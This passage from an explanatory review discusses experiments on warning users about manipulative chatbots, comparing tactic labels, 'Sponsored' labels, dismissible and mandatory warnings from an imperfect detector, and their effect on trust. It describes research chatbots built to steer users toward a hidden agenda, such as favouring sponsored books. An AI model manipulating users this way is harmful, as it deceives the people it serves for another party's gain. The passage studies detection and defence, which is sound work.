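However, the interface did more than label tactics. After the third reply, it warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also named the hidden incentive, explained how each tactic might affect them, and described what a healthier assistant would have done. Some of the effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had an agenda. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the labels, because the same users saw both the labels and the information about the agenda.

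The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the shopping study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had less effect, possibly because they identified the sponsored books but not how the chatbot's wording favoured those books.

AI Watchdog gives better evidence of how people respond to warnings from an imperfect detector. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. With warnings they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%, even though about a third of the warnings were false alarms. When people had to write a response to each warning before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

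These results cover only suggestions that the researchers designed to manipulate, so they can't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice. DISARM users rated their trust in the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among those who saw no flags. A detector that caused a similar loss of trust in an honest assistant would do harm. At a base rate of 1%, the 2019 classifier's warnings would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and neither experiment tested how people respond to warnings that unreliable.
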